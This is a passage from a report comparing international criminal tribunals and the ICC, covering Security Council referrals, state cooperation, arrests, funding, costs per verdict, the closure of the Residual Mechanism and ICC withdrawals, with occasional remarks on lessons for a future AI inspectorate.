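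Both resolutions gave the court less support than the Council had given the ICTY. In 1993 the Council had required every state to cooperate with the tribunal. The two later resolutions required cooperation from Sudan, the other parties to the Darfur conflict, and Libya, but only urged other states to cooperate. They also left the court's member states to pay for the investigations.

The referrals also exempted some foreigners. Personnel from other non-party states who served in Libya in operations authorised by the Council could be tried only by their own countries' courts. When NATO bombed Libya later in 2011, this exemption covered American pilots but not British or French pilots, whose countries had joined the treaty. The Darfur exemption was similar and also covered African Union operations, though a state could waive it. It is doubtful whether the Council can make such exemptions, since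 Article 13 lets it refer a "situation" and does not mention selecting people within one.

In May 2014 France proposed that the Security Council refer Syria to the court, with a similar exemption. Thirteen members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the draft. Syria had not joined the treaty, so the court could not act against its government for crimes at home.

Even successful referrals produced few trials. The court issued warrants for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2009 and 2010. He later visited several states parties, including Kenya, South Africa and Jordan, and none arrested him. In December 2014 the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, told the Council she was suspending active investigations in Darfur because it had done nothing to enforce the warrants. The Council could have imposed sanctions on states that received al-Bashir, but never did.

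The first conviction from a Council referral came in October 2025, twenty years after the Darfur resolution. Akane (2026), the court's president, told the General Assembly in *Presentation of the Court's Annual Report to the United Nations* that judges had convicted Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a former militia commander, on 27 counts and sentenced him to 20 years. He had surrendered in the Central African Republic in 2020. The Libya referral has taken almost as long. Its first trial, of a suspect named El Hishri whom Germany arrested and surrendered, is due to open in May 2027.

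### Postponing a case

The Council can also stop the court temporarily, by requesting a twelve-month halt under Article 16.

The United States obtained such a request within days of the court's opening. In June 2002 it vetoed an extension of the UN mission in Bosnia and threatened other peacekeeping missions unless its personnel were shielded from the court. On 12 July the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1422, asking the ICC not to proceed for twelve months with any case against personnel from non-party states over their conduct in UN operations.

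Canada and other governments objected that Article 16 was meant for particular cases whose timing might endanger peace. Resolution 1422 covered a whole class of people before the court had any such case. The Council renewed the request in 2003, with France, Germany and Syria abstaining. In June 2004, after photographs appeared of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, the United States could not find enough votes for another renewal and withdrew its proposal.

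The protection was therefore limited by the need for a new vote each year, whereas the exemptions for Darfur and Libya have no expiry date. Governments without a veto have found it harder to obtain a deferral. In November 2013 African states sought one for Kenya's president and deputy president, who were facing trial at the ICC. Seven Council members voted in favour, two fewer than the nine required, and eight abstained.

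### What evidence the ICTY could demand

War crimes cases often depend on military archives, which governments control. In January 1997 an ICTY judge ordered Croatia and its defence minister, Gojko Šušak, to produce documents for the trial of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general. The orders were subpoenas, which normally carry a threat of punishment. Croatia replied that the tribunal had jurisdiction over individuals, not states, and could not judge Croatia's national security needs.

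In the ICTY's *Judgement on the Request of the Republic of Croatia for Review* (1997), five appeals judges held unanimously that the tribunal could give binding orders to any UN member, whether or not it had taken part in the war. They called this power "novel and indeed unique", since customary law does not allow anyone to give orders to a sovereign state. They traced it to Chapter VII and Article 25 of the UN Charter. Switzerland, which was not yet a UN member, had accepted the same duty by passing a law in 1995.

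The judges did not allow unlimited searches. A request for documents had to:

- identify specific documents, not broad categories;
- explain briefly why they mattered to the trial;
- avoid placing an excessive burden on the state, for example by asking for hundreds of documents;
- allow enough time to comply.

A state could not refuse the tribunal's requests for documents on grounds of national security. The tribunal tried crimes committed in war, and military papers might show who had given an order or who knew about it, so a general right to withhold them would have defeated its purpose. The judges criticised Australian and New Zealand laws that let the authorities refuse requests on such grounds.

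The Yugoslavia tribunal offered states safeguards for sensitive documents. A single judge could read them in a closed hearing with no transcript, and the state could supply certified translations so that the tribunal's translators never saw the originals. The judge would return anything irrelevant, and the state might black out parts of the rest. In exceptional cases a minister could sign a statement explaining why a very sensitive document of little relevance should stay secret. An AI inspectorate could adapt this procedure, since governments and companies would also object to handing over sensitive documents.

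The tribunal had to address its orders to the state, and the state would decide which official should respond. The judges therefore cancelled the subpoenas to Croatia and Šušak, but the prosecutor could still request a new order against Croatia alone. They allowed subpoenas to private individuals, and to soldiers in international peace forces who had witnessed crimes. In the former Yugoslavia, investigators could also visit sites without going through the local authorities, some of whom might be implicated.

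If a state disobeyed, the tribunal could formally find it in breach and report it to the Security Council, but it could not punish the state or recommend what the Council should do. By October 1997 the tribunal's president had reported five failures to cooperate, and the Council had usually responded with a statement addressed to the government or authority concerned.

Much of the Croatian material emerged only after President Franjo Tuđman died in December 1999 and his party lost power, a delay that harmed Blaškić as well as the tribunal. The material came too late for his trial, and in March 2000 judges sentenced him to 45 years. In July 2004 appeals judges, who by then had many new documents, overturned most of his convictions and reduced the sentence to nine years.

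The Rome Statute gives states more protection. A state party may withhold evidence if disclosing it would harm its national security, after trying to reach an arrangement with the court. It can also obstruct a case without invoking that exception. In December 2014 the prosecutor dropped charges against Kenya's president, Uhuru Kenyatta, for lack of evidence, and judges later found that Kenya had failed to hand over records she had requested.

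### How the ICTY's suspects reached The Hague

By the time the ICTY closed, it had accounted for all 161 people it indicted. It completed the trials of 111 and sent 13 to national courts. The other 37 cases ended because prosecutors withdrew the charges or the accused died. The last fugitive, Goran Hadžić, was at large until July 2011, eighteen years after resolution 827.

In the 1990s Yugoslavia openly defied the tribunal. In November 1998 the Council adopted resolution 1207 under Chapter VII, by fourteen votes with China abstaining. The resolution condemned Yugoslavia for failing to execute the tribunal's warrants and demanded the "immediate and unconditional" arrest and transfer of three officers accused over the killing of some 200 prisoners near Vukovar in Croatia. It imposed no penalty, and the three did not reach The Hague until 2002 and 2003. According to the United Nations, Del Ponte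 told the Council in June 2000 that Belgrade was denying visas to her and her investigators. This prevented them from interviewing Serb victims as well.

In Bosnia, foreign soldiers could arrest suspects for the tribunal. NATO-led troops had been there since December 1995 to enforce the peace agreement, but at first they avoided making arrests. In July 1997 British soldiers seized one suspect in the Prijedor area and shot dead another who resisted. More arrests followed, and some suspects gave themselves up. Russia complained in the Security Council about the use of force to hunt people down. The troops had no access to Serbia, where several of the most wanted men were living.

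The United States and the European Union used aid and the prospect of EU membership to get Serbia and Croatia to hand over suspects. After Slobodan Milošević lost power in October 2000, the US Congress made aid conditional on cooperation with the tribunal and set a deadline of 31 March 2001. Serbian police arrested him the day after the deadline. The Serbian government flew him to The Hague on 28 June, although Yugoslavia's constitutional court had suspended the decree that allowed the transfer. At a conference the next day, donors pledged about $1.3 billion to Yugoslavia.

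In March 2005 the EU postponed membership talks with Croatia because the Croatian general Ante Gotovina was still free. The talks opened that October, after Del Ponte reported that Croatia was cooperating fully. Spanish police caught Gotovina in December. The EU also suspended talks with Serbia in 2006 over its failure to arrest Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb commander at Srebrenica. Serbia arrested the former Bosnian Serb president Radovan Karadžić in 2008, and Mladić and Hadžić in 2011.

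Belgrade had been under the same legal duty since 1993. It changed its conduct when refusal began to mean losing money and a chance of EU membership, and when politicians who wanted both came to power.

The binding duty still mattered because it made outside pressure easier to justify. The United States and the European Union were asking Serbia to obey a Council decision that applied to every UN member, rather than making a demand of their own. In the Blaškić case, the judges had held that each member had a legal interest in the others' compliance and could ask a state to end its breach.

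Pressure worked better on some states than on others, however. Dragoljub Ojdanić, Yugoslavia's defence minister, visited Moscow in May 2000 while under indictment, and Russia did not arrest him, although it was legally bound to. IWPR, a news organisation that covered the tribunals, reported that the chairman of the US Senate's foreign affairs committee responded by questioning financial credits to Russia. The Council could not impose sanctions, because Russia would have vetoed them. Rwanda was less able to resist. It suspended cooperation with the ICTR in 1999 over a ruling in favour of an accused official, then resumed it. In June 2000 its delegate complained to the Council of pressure from several countries meant to bring his government "to its knees".

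### The ICC's outstanding warrants

In late October 2026 the International Criminal Court's website listed 76 defendants, 34 of them at large. An unofficial *International Criminal Court case tracker*, updated on 12 November, counted 77 defendants, of whom 33 were at large, 15 convicted and 2 in custody or under a summons. The other 27 no longer faced charges, for example because judges had acquitted them or rejected the case, or because they had died. Some of them never reached The Hague, including Muammar Gaddafi, who died in Libya before anyone could execute his warrant. Akane reported that 32 publicly known warrants were still unexecuted at the end of the court's latest reporting year. The totals differ partly because the tracker counts one defendant twice and includes fugitives who may be dead. None of these figures includes secret warrants.

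More than two fifths of the ICC's known defendants are still at large twenty-four years after the court opened, while the ICTY had no fugitives left after eighteen years. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ICC, which keeps charging new suspects, whereas the ICTY issued its last indictments in 2004 and then had years to find those who remained. The ICC also seeks people from many countries, including some serving leaders, and has never had troops from allied states on the ground.

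The source of a state's duty to cooperate also varies from case to case. The Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Bureau on non-cooperation* (2025) deals separately with states parties, states that must cooperate because of a Security Council decision, and states that have not joined, which generally owe the court no help. Judges can report a member's failure to make an arrest to the Assembly, but the Rome Statute provides no penalty.

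The ICC has used this procedure against Italy. In January 2025 Italian police arrested Osama Elmasry Njeem, a Libyan wanted by the court for crimes against prisoners in Tripoli. Two days later Italy released him and flew him home without consulting the court. ICC judges found in October 2025 that Italy had breached its obligations, and referred the country to the Assembly in January 2026, according to Courtroom Mail.

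Putin has also visited states parties since the court issued his warrant. Mongolia received him in September 2024 and argued, unsuccessfully, that he had immunity. In March 2026 judges made a further finding against a state party for failing to arrest him, but Akane did not name the state in her speech. The warrant does still restrict his travel. In 2023 he stayed away from a summit in South Africa, which would have had to arrest him. Hungary's government hosted Netanyahu in April 2025, did not arrest him and announced that it was leaving the court. Hungary has since revoked its withdrawal.

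The Philippines did hand over a former president, Rodrigo Duterte, although its legal duty was much less clear than Italy's. It had left the treaty in 2019, and the court opened its formal investigation of his "war on drugs" only in 2021. The court kept jurisdiction over killings committed while the country was a member. In March 2025 Philippine police arrested Duterte in Manila and put him on a plane to The Hague the same day. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., had refused to cooperate with the investigation but then fell out with the Duterte family before the arrest. Judges confirmed three counts of crimes against humanity in April 2026 and set the trial for 30 November.

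Serbia and Croatia had the prospect of EU membership as a reward for surrendering suspects to the Yugoslavia tribunal, but no state or bloc has offered governments a comparable reward for surrendering suspects to the ICC. The strongest outside pressure is now against cooperation, because the United States has sanctioned the ICC and has an interest in protecting some of the people the court wants to try.

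## What each court costs and who pays

A court has to pay its judges and investigators even if governments don't hand over suspects. How a court is founded largely determines who funds it. The ICTY was a UN body, so every UN member had to contribute, including states that had doubts about its creation. The states that joined the ICC's treaty provide most of its money.

### The Council's court and the Assembly's money

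Article 17 of the UN Charter gives the General Assembly, not the Security Council, the power to approve the UN's budget and divide the cost among members. But Article 32 of the ICTY's statute, which Boutros-Ghali drafted and the Council adopted, charged the tribunal's expenses to the UN's regular budget.

Delegates objected when the Assembly's budget committee, the Fifth Committee, discussed the tribunal's funding in August 1993. The UN General Assembly's *Summary Record of the 70th Meeting* (1993) shows that India supported the tribunal but suspected the UN Secretariat of presenting the Assembly with a fait accompli. Mexico saw a "glaring contradiction" in a statute that cited Article 17 while taking the funding decision away from the Assembly. Brazil would have preferred wording that made members pay under Article 17 and left the Assembly to decide how.

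They were also arguing about who would pay more. The UN divides its regular budget by a scale based mainly on national income and uses a separate one for peacekeeping. According to the United Nations' *International Criminal Tribunals for Rwanda, Former Yugoslavia, Must Be Given Needed Resources* (1997), some developing countries at that time paid only a tenth of their regular rate under the peacekeeping scale. Industrialised permanent members of the Security Council paid their full rate plus the shortfall from these discounts.

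India and Mexico wanted to fund the tribunal under the peacekeeping scale, because it was a Chapter VII measure and the permanent members had special powers over such measures. The United States, the European Union and Canada wanted the regular scale. In the UN General Assembly's *General Assembly Official Records, Forty-ninth Session, 106th Meeting* (1995), Canada's delegate argued that a tribunal does not monitor ceasefires or escort convoys, and that permanent members have no special responsibility for justice. The United States and France stood to save money under the regular scale, which had no surcharge for permanent members. Canada would not have paid the surcharge under either scale, so its support for the regular scale was less self-interested.

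On 14 September 1993 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 47/235 without a vote. The Assembly's draft, *Financing of the International Tribunal* (1993), criticised the Secretariat's advice to the Security Council for not respecting the Assembly's role. It moved the tribunal to a separate account outside the regular budget, despite Article 32 of the tribunal's statute. It authorised $500,000 for the tribunal's first activities, less than a third of what the Secretary-General had requested.

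For almost two years the tribunal relied on short-term spending authority and internal borrowing. In December 1994 the General Assembly authorized another $7 million to keep it running through March 1995, and in April it extended the arrangement.

In July 1995 the UN General Assembly settled on a compromise, which Mexico's delegate called a delicate balance "in the distribution of dissatisfactions". Under the Assembly's *Financing of the International Tribunal* (1995), members paid half of the $44 million for 1994 and 1995 on the scale used for the UN's regular budget. For the other half, they gave up refunds due to them from the UN force in the former Yugoslavia and agreed to pay that much more for the force later. The refunds followed the peacekeeping scale, so half of the tribunal's cost did too.

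From 1998 the Assembly applied each of the two scales directly to half the costs of both the ICTY and the ICTR, according to the UN Committee on Contributions' *Tribunals*.

A Security Council resolution can therefore create a body in a day without securing its budget. Budget decisions in the General Assembly need a two-thirds majority, so the permanent members could agree on an AI inspectorate and still have to persuade most other governments to pay for it.

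### Why the ICC's members pay for the Council's referrals

Article 115 of the Rome Statute names assessed contributions from states parties and UN funds as the ICC's two main sources of money. The UN funds need the General Assembly's approval and are meant particularly for situations that the Security Council refers. Article 116 also lets the court accept voluntary contributions (University of Nottingham, *Financing*).

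Article 117 bases each member's share on the scale for the UN's regular budget, adjusted to the court's membership. The ICC Assembly of States Parties also applies the UN's maximum rates for the largest contributors and for the least developed countries. The United States and China together pay about two fifths of the UN's regular budget, but neither has joined the court. Most members therefore pay a larger percentage of the court's budget than of the UN's.

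The Case Matrix Network's commentary on Article 115 suggests that a Council referral can be seen as a service the court performs for the UN. That would be a good reason for the UN to pay, but the Council ruled out UN money in both the Darfur and Libya resolutions. The United States, which could have vetoed the Darfur referral, did not want to pay for a court it had refused to join.

The Council was again deciding a question of money that the Charter gives to the Assembly. In principle the Assembly could still approve funds for the two investigations, but it has not. The United States, China and Russia can vote for a referral without paying towards the resulting work, and most of the states that do pay have no seat on the Council.

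### What the courts have spent

The ICTY cost little at first because it had few people to try. Its costs more than tripled between 1996 and 2000 as arrests increased and trials began. IWPR's *Budget '99* (1999) reported that the tribunal's budget rose by almost half in 1999, which allowed it to recruit 200 more staff, for a total of about 900.

The figures below are examples from the courts' own budgets, UN papers and Hansard (1998), the record of the British parliament. Accounting methods differ slightly between these sources.

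| Court | Period | Budget or spending |
|---|---|---|
| ICTY | 1996 | $30.4 million |
| ICTY | 1998 | $65.6 million |
| ICTY | 2000 | $106.1 million |
| ICTY | 2010–11 | $286.0 million |
| ICTY | 2012–13 | $250.8 million |
| ICTY | 2014–15 | $180.0 million |
| ICTR | 1996 | $24.5 million |
| ICTR | 2008–09 | $268 million |
| Residual Mechanism | 2018 | $87.8 million |
| ICC | 2017 | €141.6 million |
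| ICC | 2025 | about €195 million |

The ICC's finances are healthier than its political troubles might suggest. On 30 April 2026 it held €118.4 million in its general fund, according to the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Committee on Budget and Finance* (2026). That would cover about seven months of spending at the 2025 rate. It also held €13.3 million in its working capital fund and €7.0 million in its contingency fund. Members had already paid about 94 per cent of their assessed contributions, and the court had not run short of cash. The unpaid 6 per cent would be about €12 million on a budget the size of 2025's.

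### Cost per accused and per verdict

Critics often divide a court's total spending by the number of people it has tried. IWPR's *Uncertain Future for War Crimes Tribunals* reports that the ICTY had spent nearly $1 billion by 2005. Its budget for 2006–07 was nearly $280 million, and its three budgets from 2010 to 2015 totaled $717 million. Together these come to about $2.0 billion, leaving out 2008–09 and the final two years. If 2008–09 cost about as much as the periods on either side, and the final two years cost $100 million, the total was roughly $2.4 billion.

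The ICC's budgets for its first decade totaled $900 million (about €700 million at the exchange rates of the time), according to the Denver Journal of International Law and Policy. An average of €150 million a year from 2013 to 2026 would add €2.1 billion, for a total of about €2.8 billion. By November 2026 the court had convicted 15 defendants and acquitted four.

| | ICTY | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| **Estimated total cost** | $2.4 billion | €2.8 billion |
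| **People publicly charged** | 161 | 76 |
| **Cost per person charged** | $15 million | €37 million |
| **Verdicts** | 111 | 19 |
| **Cost per verdict** | $22 million | €147 million |

By this measure an ICC verdict costs more than six times as much as an ICTY verdict. The euro has usually been worth more than the dollar, so converting the currencies would widen the gap. Adjusting for inflation would narrow it, since the ICTY spent most of its money earlier.

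Cost per verdict is a poor guide to efficiency, however, because it depends heavily on when it is calculated. By the time the ICC delivered its first verdict, a conviction in 2012, it had spent $900 million. The cost per verdict has since fallen by about four fifths, mainly because trials take years and the court had only just begun to finish them in 2012.

The cost per verdict also depends on whether governments arrest suspects. The ICC has spent money investigating more than 30 people whom no government has arrested, and it generally cannot try them in their absence. If states surrendered them all, the court's yearly costs would rise, but its cost per verdict would eventually fall.

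A permanent court has expenses that a temporary one avoids. The ICTY worked on one region and could reuse the same interpreters and historical research across cases. The ICC has to start again with new languages and authorities whenever it takes on another country. It also examines situations that never lead to charges, as it did with British soldiers in Iraq.

The cases also differ in size. Five of the ICC's convictions were for interfering with witnesses, which takes far less work to prove than genocide. Counting all verdicts equally gives a witness-bribery case the same weight as the trial of a general.

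A tribunal's total cost can be hard to establish. Opinio Juris' *Are International Criminal Tribunals a Waste of Money?* (2006) repeated a *Foreign Policy* estimate that the ICTR had cost more than $1 billion by November 2005, or $40 million for each of the 25 people it had judged. IWPR expected the ICTR to pass that total only by 2007.

### Comparisons with other trials

Scholars have tried to answer the complaint about cost by finding better comparisons. Wippman (2006), in *The Costs of International Justice*, divided the ICTY's budget by its concluded trials and got about $18 million per trial. He warned that this figure left out people indicted but not tried and cases still in progress. He then compared the tribunal with American courts on judges' pay, prosecution, defence and the length of trials.

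How expensive the ICTY looks depends on which American case it is compared with. Wippman used a Kansas study that found a median cost of $32,000 for murder trials without the death penalty, and the ICTY was hundreds of times more expensive than that. It was fairly cheap compared with the case over the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. That case cost $82.5 million for two main defendants. The bombing is the closer match because investigators had to deal with a very large crime scene and many victims, although the death penalty made the case more expensive.

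Part of the difference comes from what each budget includes. The ICTY's *The Cost of Justice* explains that the tribunal paid for investigators, interpreters, witness protection and its own detention unit. In a national system, the police and other parts of government would pay for much of this. Wippman noted that the FBI moved more than 1,000 people to and from East Africa in the eight weeks after the embassy bombings of 1998, which was more than the ICTY's staff the following year. An American court's budget would not include the cost of that operation.

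The tribunal also wholly or partly funded defence lawyers for 120 of the 133 people tried by March 2013, according to BIRN's *Hague Finances Defence for Most War Crimes Suspects* (2013). Legal aid took about 11 per cent of the yearly budget.

Ford (2014), in *Complexity and Efficiency at International Criminal Courts*, compared the ICTY's efficiency with that of the Special Court for Sierra Leone and a sample of American criminal trials, taking the complexity of cases into account. The ICTY was more efficient than the Sierra Leone court and about as efficient as complex American murder trials. It was less efficient than ordinary murder trials, but Ford considered those a bad comparison because he found that efficiency falls as cases become more complex. The ICTY also seemed much more efficient than national trials for mass atrocities, though he had little data on them.

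The average ICTY trial took 176 days in court and involved more than 120 witnesses and 2,000 exhibits, according to Ford's *The Complexity of International Trials Is Necessary* (2015). The average American murder trial takes three or four days.

Ford's approach is much fairer than dividing a court's budget by its number of verdicts, but a court has some control over how complex its trials are. A prosecutor can charge fewer crimes, and judges can limit the number of witnesses. If a court gets credit for every extra witness, it may look efficient even when it hears more witnesses than it needs.

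Neither study shows that a court was the best use of the money. African Arguments' *What Price Justice?* (2009) recounts a Sarajevo law student's claim that the ICTY's 2006–07 budget could have rebuilt the whole judicial system of the Balkans. The student gave no calculation, and rebuilt courts could not have tried leaders their own governments were protecting. The student's argument is stronger for less senior suspects, and the tribunal eventually sent some of its cases to national courts.

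### How the money runs short

A body created by the Security Council is in trouble when the states that founded it no longer want to pay for it. The permanent members paid extra for the ICTY through the UN's peacekeeping scale, and they could also help end it. In 2004, the UN froze hiring at the tribunal after member states fell behind on their payments. Wippman writes that the freeze ended in January 2005 but pressure to control costs remained strong.

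By then the Council had set target dates for finishing the tribunal's work. Amnesty International, which Wippman quotes, thought financial constraints mostly explained this timetable, but it also noted that the former Yugoslavia had become less of a priority for powerful states. Carla Del Ponte said "justice is not a fast food chain" when she objected to the pressure for speed at a seminar in Finland.

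The deadlines did not save money at first. To finish sooner, a court has to run more trials at once, which takes more staff. The ICTY's allocation for 2006–07 was its largest up to that point, although the Council wanted all the tribunal's trials finished by the end of 2008.

The General Assembly can also cut a Council-created body's budget without changing its duties. The Residual Mechanism asked for $114 million for 2018, but on 24 December 2017 the Assembly approved $87.8 million, 23 per cent less (IRMCT, 2018). The Mechanism had to draw up a cost-reduction plan immediately.

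The states that pay for a treaty-based body also approve its budget, so they can hold down budget growth every year without ever deciding to close the body. In the 2010s several of the ICC's largest contributors pressed for little or no budget growth, even as the court opened new investigations. The 2026 committee report considers preventing sustained growth in fixed costs by capping the number of staff or by requiring cuts elsewhere to offset new posts. Such limits might usefully restrain spending at a court with a stable workload, but the ICC cannot predict how many suspects it will receive in a given year.

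Members can also fail to pay. Under Article 112(8) of the Rome Statute, a member loses its vote in the Assembly of States Parties when it owes at least as much as its contributions for the previous two years. The Assembly encourages states in serious economic difficulty to agree payment plans. The voting penalty does little to protect the ICC from a rich member, which could withhold a year's contribution and still vote on the next budget.

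Financial trouble usually shows before a court has to stop work. At the ICTY, the signs were spending authority granted for only a few months at a time, borrowing, and then the hiring freeze. At a treaty-based body, the signs to watch for are late payments from large contributors and a budget that stays flat while the caseload grows. Unfilled posts are harder to interpret. In 2025 the ICC spent only 76.6 per cent of its budget for temporary staff, but it used part of the remainder to pay contractors and permanent employees.

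Donations can help fund a court, but they can also threaten its independence. They made up less than 1 per cent of the ICTY's operating budget, according to ICTY's *Support and Donations*, and paid for work such as exhuming graves. The General Assembly insisted in its 1995 resolution that gifts must not compromise the tribunal's independence. The ICC's prosecutor now relies more on donations. By the end of 2025, donors had pledged €40.27 million to a fund for technology and specialised staff, equal to about a fifth of the court's budget for that year. An AI oversight body would need to be especially careful about such gifts, since the companies it inspected would be among the most likely donors of equipment and expertise.

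### Who spreads the cost more widely

A court created by the Security Council spreads its costs more widely than the ICC does, because all 193 UN members must contribute. The UN's two largest contributors do not fund the ICC.

Making more states liable has not made payment more reliable, however. In 2026 a senior official warned the Fifth Committee that the UN's regular budget had enough cash to last only until mid-August, according to the United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time*. By 30 April members owed about $2.8 billion to that budget and $3.5 billion for peacekeeping. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for a large group of developing countries, blamed a disproportionate share of the debt on "one Member State", apparently the United States. The ICC had received nearly all of its contributions by 30 April.

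## How each court can be ended, starved or abandoned

The Security Council created the ICTY and the ICTR and decided when they would close. No organ has that power over the ICC. Its members can leave one at a time, but the greatest threat to the court in 2026 comes from the United States, which never joined and has placed the whole court under sanctions that take full effect in April 2027.

### How the Council wound up its tribunals

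Resolution 827 gave the ICTY no closing date, so the Council's control over the tribunal came mainly from the judges' terms. The General Assembly elected the judges to four-year terms from a list the Council drew up. When trials overran in later years, the Council extended the terms by resolution, often by only a year or two. Without an extension, the tribunal would still have existed in law but would have had no judges to hear its cases.

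In resolution 1503 of August 2003, the basis of what diplomats called the completion strategy, the Council asked both tribunals to finish their investigations by the end of 2004, their trials by the end of 2008 and all their work in 2010. In resolution 1534 of March 2004, it told the judges to ensure that new indictments concentrated on the most senior suspects, and required progress reports every six months. The Council gave no instructions about particular cases, but it influenced who would face trial, because the tribunals would never try middle-ranking suspects whom prosecutors had not charged by the deadline.

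Resolution 1503 also gave the Rwanda tribunal its own prosecutor. Carla Del Ponte had been prosecutor of both tribunals, and officially the work was too much for one person. Del Ponte believed she lost the Rwanda post because she had begun to investigate the army of Rwanda's new government, which had lobbied against her. Both explanations may be true. The Rwanda tribunal never tried anyone from that army.

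The tribunals missed the deadlines, partly because states had not arrested some of the most wanted suspects. Russia abstained on several later extensions of judges' terms, but no permanent member vetoed one. The ICTR closed in 2015 and the ICTY in 2017, seven years after the target date.

### The Residual Mechanism in 2026

After the tribunals closed, a court would still be needed to supervise prisoners' sentences and try fugitives. In resolution 1966 of 22 December 2010 the Council therefore created the Residual Mechanism, which inherited the tribunals' jurisdiction, so suspects could no longer escape trial by waiting for the tribunals to close. French police arrested Félicien Kabuga, a businessman accused of helping to organise the Rwandan genocide, more than four years after the ICTR closed, though he died in May 2026 without a verdict.

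The resolution called for a "small, temporary and efficient structure" that would shrink over time. It gave the Mechanism four years, then further two-year periods "unless the Council decides otherwise", according to the *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council's work. The Council reviews the Mechanism every two years, and since 2016 it has used these reviews to reappoint the chief prosecutor, Serge Brammertz. Russia has abstained each time.

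By the 2026 review the Mechanism had no trials left. It still protected about 3,200 victims and witnesses, according to the United Nations' *10059th Meeting (PM)*. It also supervised sentences, kept the archives and helped national prosecutors. In December 2025 its president, Graciela Gatti Santana, supported moving the archives and the technical side of the help for prosecutors to the UN Secretariat. Russia wanted to move everything, including the judicial work, and called the Mechanism's continued existence absurd given its "completely empty judicial basket".

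Russia's complaint had some substance. In February 2026 the UN's internal auditors found that the Mechanism's mandate was still relevant but its structure was "no longer fit for purpose". They warned that without a clear plan for finishing, it might continue longer than its work justified. UN News' *Security Council weighs future of UN war crimes mechanism as closure nears* (2026) reports that at the Council's June debate, members broadly agreed that the Mechanism should close but disagreed on how fast. The United States wanted a "responsible and expeditious conclusion", while many delegations warned against moving too quickly.

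The Council normally begins its review with a presidential statement, a formal text that needs the agreement of all fifteen members. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which was responsible for drafting it, circulated several versions between March and May. Russia kept asking for a firm deadline, and the Congolese delegation gave up on the statement. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) lists it among several that failed that year. China, which held the Council presidency in May, instead asked the Secretariat to obtain the information the Council needed for its review.

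Brammertz's term as prosecutor ended on 30 June without a resolution to renew it. Three days later the Russian foreign ministry declared that the Mechanism itself had ceased to exist, because the Council had not adopted the resolution the Mechanism needed to continue, according to *Русија* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Србија. The Council was still deadlocked on 27 July. Latif (2026) wrote in a Bosnian newspaper article, *Kraj Haga, sloboda za Mladića?*, that Russia, with China's support, was trying to use the prosecutor's reappointment to obtain the Mechanism's first fixed closing date. Most other members refused. Latif also wrote that the Mechanism's legal mandate had not ended.

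The text of resolution 1966 supports Latif. The Mechanism continues unless the Council decides otherwise, and the Council had not done so. Russia's best argument is that each new two-year period follows a review, and that the Council had not completed one in 2026. But the resolution doesn't require a review to end in another resolution. If it did, the words "unless the Council decides otherwise" would have little purpose.

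The dispute also concerned one prisoner, Ratko Mladić. In May, Gatti Santana refused to grant him humanitarian release, although she accepted that he was near the end of his life. Russia called the refusal inhumane and demanded his release. If the Council closed the Mechanism, another body would have to decide such requests, and governments would negotiate over which one.

### When the veto protects a body

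A permanent member can veto a resolution that closes a body just as it can veto one that creates it. Lawyers call the power to block closure the reverse veto. UN sanctions on Iraq had no end date, so in the 1990s the reverse veto helped the United States and Britain keep them in place after other permanent members had begun to favour easing them. To impose a closing date on the Mechanism, Russia needs nine votes and no veto from Britain, France or the United States.

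A body loses this protection if its mandate expires unless the Council renews it. A panel of experts monitored UN sanctions on Iran under a mandate that ran until 26 September 2026. On 17 September the United States proposed an extension, and eleven members voted for it, but Russia and China vetoed the proposal, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, reports that the two governments considered the sanctions themselves to have lapsed under the 2015 nuclear deal. Two votes were enough to end the monitoring, whereas the Mechanism's critics needed at least nine to close the Mechanism.

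Russia used the prosecutor's term to get around this protection. The Mechanism's statute lets the Secretary-General reappoint its judges after consulting the presidents of the Council and the General Assembly, but only the Council can appoint the prosecutor. A permanent member can therefore keep the post empty and offer to fill it in return for a closing date. A founder who wants a Council-created body to last should give it a mandate that continues by default and let its senior officials stay in office until the Council agrees on successors.

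The same clause makes a resolution harder to pass. A permanent member that votes for a body with no end date may later be unable to close it, and governments that have watched the argument over the Mechanism will probably ask for an expiry date.

At the ICC, no single state can hold up an appointment. The members elect the judges and the prosecutor for non-renewable nine-year terms. A majority can also remove a prosecutor. On 24 July 2026, 82 of the 125 members voted to dismiss Karim Khan over allegations of sexual misconduct (Plachta 2026, *ICC State Parties Remove the Top Prosecutor Over Sexual Misconduct Allegations*).

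### Leaving the ICC

Under Article 127 of the Rome Statute, a member state can withdraw by notifying the UN Secretary-General in writing. The withdrawal takes effect a year later, or on a later date if the state names one. The state must still pay what it owed as a member and cooperate with investigations and cases that began before the withdrawal took effect. The court can also continue any matter it was already considering by then.

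| State | Notice or announcement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Notice in October 2016 | Revoked in March 2017 |
| Burundi | Notice on 27 October 2016 | Left on 27 October 2017 |
| The Gambia | Notice in November 2016 | Revoked in February 2017 |
| Philippines | Notice on 17 March 2018 | Left on 17 March 2019 |
| Hungary | Notice on 2 June 2025 | Revoked; still a member |
| Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger | Joint announcement on 22 September 2025 | Apparently still serving out their notice in November 2026 |
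| Chad | Announcement on 27 July 2026 | Still a member in November 2026 |
| Tajikistan | Withdrawal reported in November 2026 | Still a member in November 2026 |

Only Burundi and the Philippines have left the ICC, and the court continued its work on both countries afterwards. ICC judges authorised an investigation into killings and torture in Burundi on 25 October 2017, two days before the withdrawal took effect. In the Philippines, the prosecutor opened a preliminary examination of Rodrigo Duterte's "war on drugs" in February 2018, a month before the government gave notice, and Duterte was in The Hague seven years later. Leaving therefore protects a government mainly against charges over what it does after the one-year notice period ends.

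The year's delay also gives governments time to change their minds. In South Africa, the High Court ruled that the government could not give notice without parliament's approval. After Yahya Jammeh lost the Gambia's presidential election, his successor cancelled the withdrawal. Hungary gave notice after Netanyahu's visit and later revoked it.

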